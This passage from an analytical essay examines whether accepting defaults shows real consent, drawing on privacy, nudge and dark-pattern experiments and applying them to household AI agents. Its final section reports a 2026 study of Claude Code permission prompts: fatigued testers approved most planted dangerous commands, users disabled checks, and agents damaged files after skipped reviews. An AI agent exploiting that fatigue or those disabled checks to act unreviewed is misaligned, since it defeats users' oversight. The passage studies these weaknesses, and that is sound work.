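The MIT students started without a wallet. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested what happens when people already have one of the options. At a mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered women entering two clothing stores a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy for an experiment about the card. One kind of card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name.

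Some of the 349 women received the anonymous card and others the named one, and all of them could swap their card for the other kind. Two further groups chose between the cards without first receiving either.

| Starting position | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% (37 of 71) |
| No card, anonymous card described first | 42.2% (35 of 83) |
| No card, anonymous card described second | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
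| Held the named $12 card | 9.7% (6 of 62) |

Swapping took almost no effort, since the shopper only had to drop one card into a bin and take another from the bin beside it. Every shopper also knew she had a choice, because an assistant explained both cards and asked which she wanted, and she ticked a box to confirm. The women evidently understood the offer, since 95.7% of a fifth group chose the $12 card when it was the anonymous one.

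Because the women received their starting cards at random, the groups should have contained similar proportions of privacy-minded shoppers. The gap of 42 percentage points between the top and bottom rows therefore implies that at least about four in ten women would have chosen differently if they had started with the other card.

Acquisti and colleagues also estimate the gap in dollars. A woman who kept the anonymous card turned down $2 for her data, while a woman who gave up the named card paid $2 to protect it. If everyone who ended with the anonymous card valued her privacy at $2 and everyone else at nothing, the average value was $1.04 among those who started with privacy and $0.19 among those who started without it. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary goods. The assumption is crude, but Solove cites a survey by Winegar and Sunstein that found an even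 larger gap. People would pay $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up.

A company that switches on a household agent and then lets the household switch it off puts the household in the position of the women at the mall who started with the named card. If households behave as those women did, few will switch the agent off, and many of those that keep it would have declined it if it had been off when the company offered it.

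### Acceptance as a revealed preference

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Several scholars whom Solove quotes think regulators should trust revealed preferences. The law professor James Cooper argues that surveys show only that privacy has some value, while real behaviour shows that consumers are "largely comfortable with the tradeoffs they make in their digital lives". Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, writes that most people don't mind exchanging their data for services, and that the few who do can change their settings.

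They have good evidence. In a German experiment, one online store sold DVDs for one euro less than another but asked for the customer's monthly income and date of birth. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper store, although 75% said they had a very strong interest in data protection. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that the participants showed no preference between the stores even when the prices were equal. People can say in a survey that privacy matters without giving up the money or convenience that protecting it can require.

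Strahilevitz and Kugler, whom Solove cites, found that consumers believed they had authorized controversial data practices by Google, Yahoo and Facebook, whether they had read a vague or a precise description of them. This belief is therefore poor evidence of informed consent, which depends on understanding.

On this view, a household that accepts an agent has decided that the convenience is worth the data, and a rule requiring more questions would burden everyone for the sake of a worried minority. The argument is fairly strong when somebody reads what an agent does, pays for it and uses it every day. The MIT results also partly support it, since most students picked a bank-like wallet even when it wasn't listed first, and those who saw the comparison moved further towards the convenient option.

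The gift card experiment is harder for defenders of revealed preference to explain. If choices reveal how much people value privacy, similar women choosing between the same two cards valued it very differently depending on which card they started with. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that arguments from revealed preference lose their normative force when starting positions and the order of description can change decisions this much. Defenders could correctly reply that about half the women who started with the anonymous card still sold their privacy for $2, but they would then have to explain why those women's choices should count for more, or less, than the choices of the women who started with the named card.

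The argument also assumes that people know what they are trading, and many do not. Cooper says that consumers give up data for little in return even when they are "fully aware of the trades they are making". But in a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. A Prime member who did nothing when Amazon installed Alexa+ showed, at most, that going back did not seem worth the effort given what they knew about it at the time. Some members did not know about the change.

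### Small costs and framing

A second group of scholars takes people's stated concern for privacy seriously and attributes the paradox to the conditions in which they choose. They point to haste, a preference for immediate rewards, misleading design and the effort of changing a setting. The MIT experiment illustrates the role of effort. More than half the students (55%) tried to encrypt their message with PGP, but only 49% of those who tried succeeded, and the rest went back to the easier route. Counting only the encrypted messages would have suggested that about a quarter of students were interested in encryption.

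Sprigman and Tontrup suggest another cause in *Privacy Decision-making and the Effects of Privacy Choice Architecture*. Based on three experiments, they argue that people judge privacy choices with a rule of thumb for telling good intentions from bad ones in person, which misleads them online. This could help explain the effect of the encryption text at MIT, since students may have taken it as a sign that the organisers were looking after them. The rule of thumb might matter more with household agents, which talk to people in a friendly voice, though that is speculation.

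If this account is right, a household's acceptance is weak evidence of informed consent whenever refusing takes more effort than accepting. The practical response is to make refusing as easy as accepting and to describe the agent accurately before switching it on.

Removing these influences altogether is probably impossible. An active choice removes the preset answer, but one option still has to come first. In the mall, even the women who started without a card were more likely to choose the anonymous one when they heard about it first (42% against 27%, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). A company can randomise the order so that its totals don't favour one option, but it still won't know which households the order influenced.

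It would also be wrong to assume that manipulation explains every acceptance. Several women who took the named card said they didn't mind if people knew what they bought, and there is no obvious reason to disbelieve them.

### Solove's reply

Solove thinks the evidence of distortion defeats the argument from revealed preference, but he also denies that there is a paradox. People can say they value privacy and still hand over a piece of data without contradiction, because the first expresses a general attitude and the second is a judgment about the risk of giving that data to a particular recipient at a particular time.

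His main example is a customer who tells an online bookstore the name of her favourite book in return for a $1 discount. Her choice shows at most that she thought the risk of telling this store was low enough to accept for $1, not that she values privacy, or even the privacy of that fact, at $1. She expects the store to use the information for advertising and to keep it reasonably secure. If the book attacked her employer and her boss were going to see the answer, she might refuse a much larger sum.

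People also keep some of their privacy after disclosing data. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2020) found that consumers still have strong expectations about how a firm will treat their information after they disclose it. The German DVD stores, for example, had to comply with European data protection law, so customers who revealed their income could reasonably expect some limits on its use.

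The reply fits the MIT pizza result well. Athey and colleagues compare that result with a survey in which 60% of respondents said they would never be happy to hand over their contacts. But the students gave only a few names to people at their own university, and the addresses were already in its directory. They mainly revealed who their friends were. Someone could object to handing over a whole contact list and still name three friends in exchange for a pizza without being inconsistent.

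The wallet choices are a harder test of Solove's argument. The students had rated tracking in digital wallets by their peers, the company and the government, and then chose among wallets that differed in exactly those respects. If attitudes fail to predict behaviour because they are too general, these more specific ratings should have done better, but they hardly predicted the students' choices. Solove could plausibly answer that a student may care about tracking and still see little danger in it when only $100 is at stake. But that can't explain why the order in which the wallets were listed affected the choice. The gift cards raise the same difficulty, since the data, the recipient and the $2 difference in value were the same for every shopper, whichever card she started with.

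His reply explains why attitudes and choices can differ, while framing explains why people decide differently when the same choice is presented differently. The two explanations are compatible. Under either one, a person's acceptance is narrow or unreliable evidence, and a company has no grounds to treat it as broad permission.

For a household, Solove's argument mainly implies that an acceptance covers only what the person was deciding about. Somebody who lets an agent hear requests for music has judged the risk of that, but not the risk of letting it unlock the door or pass details of old conversations to outside developers, even if a company obtained all of these permissions with one click. Solove also doubts that better choices would solve the problem, because nobody can manage privacy across thousands of organisations.

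Cofone agrees that the paradox is a misnomer, but puts more weight on uncertainty. He ran an online field experiment to test whether uncertainty or temptation better explains why people disclose data. People who know that they give in to temptation should want to restrict their later choices, as a dieter might by keeping no cake in the house. People who are unsure what will happen to their data should prefer to be able to change their minds. His participants favoured flexibility over commitment, which suggests that they disclosed data because they couldn't judge the risk, not because an immediate reward tempted them. If the same is true of household agents, a family has good reason to want an acceptance that it can easily revise once it sees what the agent does. Alexa+ offers less than that, because its command restores only part of the earlier setup.

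### From wallets to homes

The MIT experiment is a poor guide to how much a preset would affect choices. Students had to choose one of four wallets, with no default. Listing a bank-like wallet first raised its share by 13 percentage points, but a household that ignores an upgrade notice doesn't look at a list at all. A preset may well have a stronger effect, and measuring it would require experiments that vary the preset.

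The participants were unusual too. About a third of the MIT students rated themselves strong programmers, so the average household would probably be no better than they were at choosing technology that fits its concerns. But the students had little reason to try hard, since the money was a gift and only 13% of them were using bitcoin regularly by February 2016. Parents deciding whether to put a camera in a child's bedroom have far more at stake and may think about it much longer. The mall experiment included only women, and they may have trusted the researchers who would see their purchases more than they would trust a company.

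In 2000, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt ran an experiment that was closer to using a household agent, in that people shopped online with the help of a humanlike chatbot. Solove reports that participants first had to sign an agreement that their data would be sold to an anonymous buyer. The researchers deliberately included personal questions that had no legitimate purpose, and most people answered enough of them in a single session to build a revealing profile. They may have assumed their answers would do no harm. Still, if people told a crude chatbot this much, they will probably tell a fluent agent at home at least as much.

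Unlike a wallet, an agent stays in the home for years. A family can learn from experience what the agent does and turn it off, so long use is better evidence of agreement than a student's single choice. But the company can add abilities to the agent over time, while neither the wallets nor the gift cards in the experiment changed after people chose them.

Both experiments measured what people would disclose, but neither tested whether they would let software act for them. A shopper's decision to reveal where she spends her money in exchange for $2 doesn't show whether she would let software make purchases for her.

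## Experiments on default settings and dark patterns

The MIT students had to pick a wallet before they could continue, whereas a household that receives an AI agent through an automatic upgrade gets it by doing nothing. Researchers measure the effect of a preset by making the same offer to randomly assigned groups and changing only the answer that applies if a person ignores the question. Others have run similar experiments on dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Most of this research concerns websites, surveys, health and money, so it is a better guide to how presets work than to how strongly any one preset would affect a home.

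### A request to be contacted again

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse studied 277 members of an online panel who were answering a health survey. They showed each person a single checkbox asking for permission to contact them about more surveys. They varied the wording beside the box and whether it was already ticked.

| Wording | Box on arrival | If the person does nothing | Agreed to contact |
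|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | Empty | No contact | 48.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Empty | Contact | 96.3% |
| "Notify me" | Ticked | Contact | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Ticked | No contact | 69.2% |

The usual opt-in form has an empty "Notify me" box, and the usual opt-out form has an empty "Do NOT notify me" box. Twice as many people agreed under the opt-out, although the surveys on offer were the same. They only had to leave the box empty to be counted, which is weak evidence that they agreed.

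People skipping the question doesn't explain the whole difference, since 69.2% unticked the "Do NOT notify me" box, and hardly anyone would have done so if nobody had read it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a ticked box makes some people notice that there is a decision to make. The gap between the two presets was about 5 points with ticked boxes, compared with 48 with empty ones. The wording changed along with the preset, so the tick may not explain all of the narrowing. Still, an empty box is easy to overlook, as is an upgrade notice on a kitchen speaker. Johnson and colleagues also cite a survey in which 69% of American internet users did not know how they had signed up for email lists.

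In a second experiment, 235 people saw a "Yes" and a "No" button. Some people started with one button already selected, while the rest started with neither selected and had to choose before they could finish the questionnaire.

| Preset | Agreed, "Notify me" | Agreed, "Do NOT notify me" |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| None | 88.5% | 70.8% |
| No contact | 59.9% | 44.2% |

Changing the preset from contact to no contact lowered agreement by about 30 points with either wording. The researchers found no sign that education or years of internet use made people less susceptible, but with only about 39 people per condition, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

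### A larger replication

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. This time the preset made no overall difference. When the preset was contact, 60.5% agreed, and when it was no contact, 61.1% did. With the "Notify me" wording, slightly more people still agreed when the preset was contact (93.1% against 88.6%), but with "Do NOT notify me", fewer did (27.6% against 33.6%).

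The wording, however, made a large difference. Agreement to receive surveys was 91.7% with "Notify me" and 28.9% with "Do NOT notify me". Many people probably missed the word "NOT", since it is unlikely that one word changed so many minds about receiving surveys.

Another result in the same paper supports this interpretation. The researchers asked about half the participants whether they wanted more information about organ donation. Only 24.9% were recorded as agreeing to receive it when the text was "Send me more information", but 64.6% were when it was "Do NOT send me more information", the opposite of the wording's effect on the survey question. Careless reading would produce both results. Most people wanted the surveys and pressed "Yes", while most did not want the information and pressed "No", and under the negative wording each button recorded the opposite of what they meant. For the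 surveys, 92% pressed "Yes" to "Notify me" and 71% still pressed "Yes" to "Do NOT notify me".

If that is right, a company can have a record of a deliberate click from somebody who intended to refuse, even when no option was preset. A household agent that is about to gain access to a payment card could guard against this by restating the person's answer in plain words ("I can now buy things with your card") and letting them correct it.

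The same participants imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to register as organ donors. Registration was 73.5% when the state enrolled people by default and 62.5% when it did not. Johnson and Goldstein's original experiment, published in 2003, found 82% and 42%. The replication therefore found a default effect, but a smaller one, of 11 percentage points instead of 40.

### Why people keep a preset

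*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three causes of the default effect: the effort of changing a preset, the impression that the preset is recommended, and the use of the preset as a reference point. These causes can operate together, and each has different implications for consent.

The simplest reason people keep a default is effort. Keeping a preset takes less work than changing it, and designers can make the difference as large as they like. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarized statement. Someone who keeps an agent for this reason has shown only that getting rid of it seemed like more trouble than living with it. They may never have wanted the agent, and may dislike it, though not enough to remove it.

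People may also treat a preset as advice from whoever chose it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which presets had less influence on people who distrusted whoever chose them. A patient who follows a doctor's advice to have an operation can still give informed consent, because the doctor has to explain the risks and act in the patient's interest. But Amazon earns money when customers shop through Alexa, so a household that accepts the automatic upgrade as a recommendation may be mistaken about why Amazon chose it.

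People can also judge the alternatives by comparing them with the preset. Losing something usually feels worse than gaining the same thing feels good, which may be why the shoppers who started with an anonymous gift card were much keener to keep it. People influenced in this way may have thought carefully and may sincerely prefer the preset, which is closer to informed consent than accepting it out of inertia. But their preference doesn't show that the company picked the right preset, because some people would have come to sincerely prefer the opposite one if they had started with it.

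To find out which causes of default effects matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each of 58 sets of results was likely to involve each cause. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a reference point, but effort made no measurable difference. The researchers warn against reading much into the finding on effort, since the coders could only guess from each study's design and few experiments had varied the effort of switching. The finding therefore doesn't justify making an AI agent's off switch hard to find.

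In four experiments, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that short decision times increased the advantage of presets that favoured taking an action. People often hear from a household device while they are cooking or getting children out of the door, so a quick "yes" then is probably weaker evidence of informed consent than the same answer from someone who isn't busy.

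The review article *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes that people's susceptibility to nudges does not depend on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. Nudges, such as presets, change how options appear but leave all of them available. A notice that a feature is on by default still helps people who want to turn it off, but it may not make acceptance by those who leave it on more informative.

### The average effect and the dispute over publication bias

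Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, in a meta-analysis. On average, opt-outs produced more acceptance than opt-ins by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them). In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference was 27 percentage points. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. They varied widely, with 46 results showing a clear increase, ten no clear effect and two a decrease.

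Defaults can also affect real decisions about substantial sums of money. Johnson and colleagues (2002) describe car insurance in two American states, where drivers could pay hundreds of dollars more for a fuller right to sue after an accident. In the state where the standard policy included this right, 75% of drivers kept it, compared with 20% who added it in the other state. They also cite a retirement plan in which participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86% after the employer began enrolling them automatically. Neither comparison assigned people to defaults at random.

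An average of published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished, a problem known as publication bias. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) set off a dispute about this with *The effectiveness of nudging*, which combined more than 450 results on nudges of all kinds. They found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and an effect of 0.62 for default settings. They acknowledged that publication bias had probably inflated the overall average.

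Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the corrected data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines several statistical models of how results go missing and gives more weight to the models that fit best. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study. Mertens and colleagues classify presets, along with other changes to the arrangement of options, as "structure".

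| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Structure, including presets | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

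Under this method, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value. When Maier and colleagues used all the results, the evidence was about evenly balanced between structure nudges having some average effect and having none. When they used only the most precise results, the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The correction removed almost all of the estimated effect of information and reminders, but it left open whether structure nudges, which include presets, have an average effect.

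Three other groups of researchers have commented on the same data. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also obtained corrected average effects near zero, between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as one of a few exceptions. They based this exception on the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their paper adds no independent evidence that defaults work.

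Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, rejected both the averages and the corrections. The largest effect on food choices in the data came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta and found that customers ate more, which doesn't help predict what a preset will do. They added that publication bias can also work in the opposite direction, because researchers may not bother to test presets whose effects everyone expects. Jachimowicz and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their own data, where the studies they estimated to be missing had larger effects. Including those studies raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80, but the team advised caution about that result because the effects varied so much.

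The most recent criticism is Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). In the data, 91% of estimated effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. Those may exist, but the same data could also arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Even under the models' assumptions, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

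Maier and colleagues had already conceded part of this point in *Rejoinder*, their Bayesian Spectacles reply to the Data Colada post. They wrote that with hindsight they would title their paper "No Overall Evidence", since some nudges may well work. They still estimated that only 21.5% of effects in academic studies of nudges exceed 0.3.

None of these corrections separates presets from the other structure nudges, so the organ donation replication is probably the best check on the size of the default effect. It was preregistered and used a large sample. Its 11-point difference converts to about 0.24 on the scale of the 2019 meta-analysis, roughly a third of the published average. The replication still found a default effect, but 27 points is too confident a forecast for any particular product, and the effect can disappear, as it did with the survey request. Households might be more affected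 than the participants in these experiments if switching an agent off takes several steps, or less affected if they care more about a microphone in the kitchen than about a hypothetical donor form.

### Making it harder to decline

Designers can choose a default setting with neutral intentions. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into acting.

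Luguri and Strahilevitz told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then randomly varied what they had to do to decline. According to the summary reproduced on the website Deceptive Design, people who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay in the plan as the control group, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely.

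These ratios let us estimate what share of acceptances the design caused. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people in the control group stayed. Then more than 20 of every 100 stayed under the mild design and almost 40 under the aggressive one. Because people were assigned to the designs at random, about 10 of every 100 in each group would have stayed anyway. More than half of those who stayed under the mild design, and nearly three quarters under the aggressive one, would have left if leaving had been easier, so a company would be wrong to count most of them as willing customers. These proportions are the same whatever the control group's actual rate was.

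The experiment also gives defenders of automatic enrolment some support. If the aggressive design almost quadrupled the share of people who stayed, the control group's share can't have been much above a quarter, because no share can exceed 100%. So most people in the control group declined a plan they were already enrolled in. Automatic enrolment seems to leave people reasonably free when they learn about it at once and have a simple way out.

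Amazon's upgrade to Alexa+ only partly met those conditions, since people could not leave until after the upgrade and some apparently never saw the notice. The participants in the experiment did see the question. They also had less reason to hesitate, because declining an insurance-like plan disrupts nothing at home, while leaving Alexa+ means another change to a device the whole family uses.

### Cookie notices

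Website consent notices are the nearest thing to a mass trial of default acceptance. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,000 notices from popular European sites. About 86% gave visitors no real choice, only information or a button to confirm it. 57% steered visitors towards accepting, for instance by highlighting the "accept" button, hiding the settings behind a faint link or ticking boxes in advance.

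They then spent four months showing different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, in three experiments:

- **Position (14,135 visitors).** People interacted most with a notice at the bottom left of the screen and least with a bar at the top. The researchers attribute this mainly to how important the content behind the notice was.
- **Choices and steering (36,530 visitors).** More people accepted tracking when they could only accept or decline everything than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting or preselecting the "accept" option had a large effect.
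- **Wording (32,225 visitors).** "This site uses cookies" led more people to interact with the notice than "This site collects your data", but made them less likely to allow cookies. A link to the privacy policy did not increase interaction.

When every option was off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes. This suggests that few visitors cared enough about cookies to go looking for the settings, which makes the high acceptance rates that websites get from preselected boxes look like poor evidence of consent. The remaining visitors didn't necessarily object to cookies, since some will have ignored the notice and others may have allowed one purpose but not the rest. An opt-in that requires several clicks from someone who came to buy something will miss some willing people, just as an opt-out includes some unwilling ones.

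The researchers also invited visitors to take a short survey, and just over a hundred answered. A common reason for accepting was the belief that the website would not work otherwise. If that belief was false, the acceptance was not properly informed. People could easily make the same mistake at home by assuming that the lights or the doorbell will stop working unless they accept a new agent.

The comparison between one decision and several is probably the most useful result for household agents. More people will accept a single request covering listening, purchasing and unlocking doors than will accept separate requests, so a single acceptance is weaker evidence of consent to any one of them. Utz and colleagues recommend asking by category of purpose, which their survey respondents preferred to a list of companies. They also warn against overwhelming people, and respondents wanted a solution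 that did not interrupt them on every website. A household could plausibly answer three or four such questions when setting up an agent, but would not tolerate thirty.

A family setting up an agent has more reason to be careful than a shopper dismissing a cookie notice, who wants to reach the page behind it and may never return. But the company will also have many more chances to ask the family again.

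### Televisions, speakers and suggestions

Home devices have dark patterns too, although they are hard to distinguish from ordinary selling. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Pattern Research from Lior Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri* quotes a Consumer Reports article about Amazon's Fire TV. Much of the home screen promoted programmes that required a Prime subscription, then $139 a year, so someone looking for a free film had to spend a second or two scrolling past them. Supermarkets also put their most profitable goods at eye level, and few people would call that manipulation. But a television owner sees the home screen every evening, on a device they have already paid for, and Amazon can rearrange it at any time. The example does not include how many people subscribed as a result.

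Voice interfaces allow different tricks than screens do. A smart speaker cannot shrink the "decline" button or print it in grey, but it has to present options one after another, and a question such as "Shall I set that up for you?" leaves out the alternatives. The listener also cannot look back at the wording. If thousands of people can miss a capitalized "NOT" on a screen, people in a noisy kitchen are likely to misunderstand a spoken negative question even more often. The implied recommendation may also be stronger, because the request comes in the same helpful voice that answers the family's other questions.

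AI agents add presets of their own. Each item in a plan like IoTGPT's bedroom plan, which the person reviewed only once, is a default, since it goes ahead unless someone objects. For a humidifier, this is a sensible way to save effort. But if the plan includes a purchase or a message to an outside firm, the experiments on presets suggest that some people will approve an item they would not have asked for. A designer could test this by leaving the item out for a random half of users and counting how many add it themselves.

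With only two groups, that test would exaggerate the problem. Some users would have liked the item but not thought of it, and part of what people want from an agent is to suggest such things. The agent could ask a third group about the item without including it in the plan, which would help distinguish users who want the item from those who accept it without noticing.

### Presets that people would have chosen anyway

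Defenders of presets can reply that high acceptance under an opt-out may be the right outcome. If most people want a feature, turning it on by default saves them trouble, and an opt-in would leave many of them without something they would enjoy. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, gives this some support, since it reports that a nudge's influence depends on whether it favours an option the person already wanted.

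Several of the experiments included a group with no preset, which makes it possible to check.

| Request | Preset "on" | No preset | Preset "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More surveys, 2002 ("Notify me") | 89.2% | 88.5% | 59.9% |
| More surveys, 2023 ("Notify me") | 93.1% | 93.4% | 88.6% |
| Organ donation, 2023 | 73.5% | 69.7% | 62.5% |

In all three rows, people who had to choose answered much like those whose preset was "on". Fewer people agreed under the opt-in, and the gap was largest in 2002, when agreement was almost 29 points lower than among people who had to choose. These results count against the assumption that an opt-in reveals what people really want. However, Johnson and colleagues cautioned that their participants had just volunteered for one survey and were therefore unusually willing to hear about others.

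By contrast, most people declined the identity theft plan when declining was easy, so a design that kept them in did not serve a wish they already had. The 27-point average in the 2019 meta-analysis doesn't show which of these cases is typical, because Jachimowicz and colleagues compared only opt-ins with opt-outs. A gap between the two could mean that opt-outs include unwilling people, that opt-ins leave out willing ones, or both.

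An experiment that includes an active choice can tell them apart. Amazon, for example, could have divided eligible Prime members at random into three groups. One would get Alexa+ automatically, with the command for leaving. Another would keep the original Alexa and hear how to upgrade. The last would get an accurate description of what Alexa+ can do and have to answer yes or no, with both answers equally easy and in random order. The share of automatic acceptances that depended on the preset is then at least:

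**(acceptance with preset "on" − acceptance with no preset) ÷ acceptance with preset "on"**

For organ donation, the estimated minimum share of people who kept the default only because it was the default is (73.5 − 69.7) ÷ 73.5, or about 5%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. In the invented example of voice purchasing, where 98% of households kept the preset and 50% accepted when asked, the minimum is 49%. The true share could be higher because some people who would have said yes if asked may switch off an agent that was turned on without asking them. They partly offset the people who kept it only because it was already on.

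Even if acceptance totals match under both designs, different people may be accepting under each. To test this, researchers could describe the feature accurately to some households before assigning any preset, ask whether they want it, and later see which households keep it. The likelihood ratio is the rate of keeping the feature among households that wanted it, divided by the rate among those that did not. Asking beforehand might make people more alert, so researchers would also need a group that was not asked, to check that both groups behave alike.

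A preset that passes these tests suits most people, which is a good reason to use it when mistakes do little harm. But it does not mean that everyone else has consented. If nine in ten households would choose voice purchasing, switching it on for all of them gives one in ten a feature they would have refused. Unwanted permission to spend a household's money can do much more harm than an unwanted survey invitation, which wastes a few seconds.

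## Approval prompts and the 2026 Claude Code study

A permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action or one kind of access, leads to informed consent only if the person reads it. Someone who reads "Pay the plumber $180?" knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse without giving up the agent, so asking before each action seems to avoid the main weakness of a one-time acceptance. But people read prompts less carefully as they repeat, a decline that researchers call approval fatigue.

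Phones had a version of this problem long before AI agents did. Android used to list an app's permissions on a screen during installation, and in 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied how people responded. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the study found that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. Each app showed its screen once, whereas an agent can ask for dozens of approvals in a day.

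The most detailed figures for AI agents come from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For most of its history, it asked for approval before most such actions unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the prompts and that the repeated clicking led to approval fatigue.

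### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

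Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
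| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few mistakes that the software check missed, so using both would have been little safer than using the check alone. If a tester had reviewed everything the check let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers were also worse at spotting the commands that the check missed (6 of 116, about 5%) than those it caught (137 of 937, about 15%).

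Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position, so part of the drop could have another cause. For instance, people who get through 50 prompts in a session may click faster from the start.

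It is also a fairly reasonable way to behave. After 50 harmless requests, the next one is probably harmless too, and reading it closely is probably a waste of time. But the prompts exist to catch the rare harmful request.

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from other software, or may not have understood what they were reading. A household agent that asked only a few times a day would avoid the worst of the fatigue, but the early figure suggests that users might still approve many dangerous requests.

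### What users approve and what they reject

The approval rate among Claude Code's actual users had reached 97% by August. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because attentive users would also approve about 97% of requests if that share were routine. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

The study's best evidence is its comparison of command approvals with the plans Claude Code can propose. Users reject 39% of these plans, though the same people hardly ever refuse a command. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when it presents something they can judge. With a plan, they can review the whole job before work begins instead of being interrupted to approve a single step.

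The two rejection rates measure different things, however. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, someone who declines a plan can stay in planning mode and tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% were probably asking for a better plan rather than objecting to the agent's powers. The comparison shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

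Users had also found ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The study's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether both figures are shares of all active users. If they are, nearly half let the agent run almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

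These settings are better evidence of what someone wants than a click on "approve", because someone had to change them. But that person may only have wanted to stop the prompts. A programmer who allows all Python programs after the fortieth prompt has not necessarily decided that the agent should be free to run any Python program. The equivalent in a home would be someone who tires of confirming small grocery orders and tells the agent to stop asking about all purchases.

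*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what would happen (a few reports involved both). In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script with an ordinary-looking name. The prompt didn't show the code inside, so approving it authorized whatever the script contained.

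### How much an approval reveals

The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier for one-time acceptances, can be applied to a single prompt by treating ordinary commands as ones that users want and the dangerous command as one they don't. Users approved 97% of ordinary prompts, and testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones (910 of 1,053):

**97 ÷ 86.4 ≈ 1.12**

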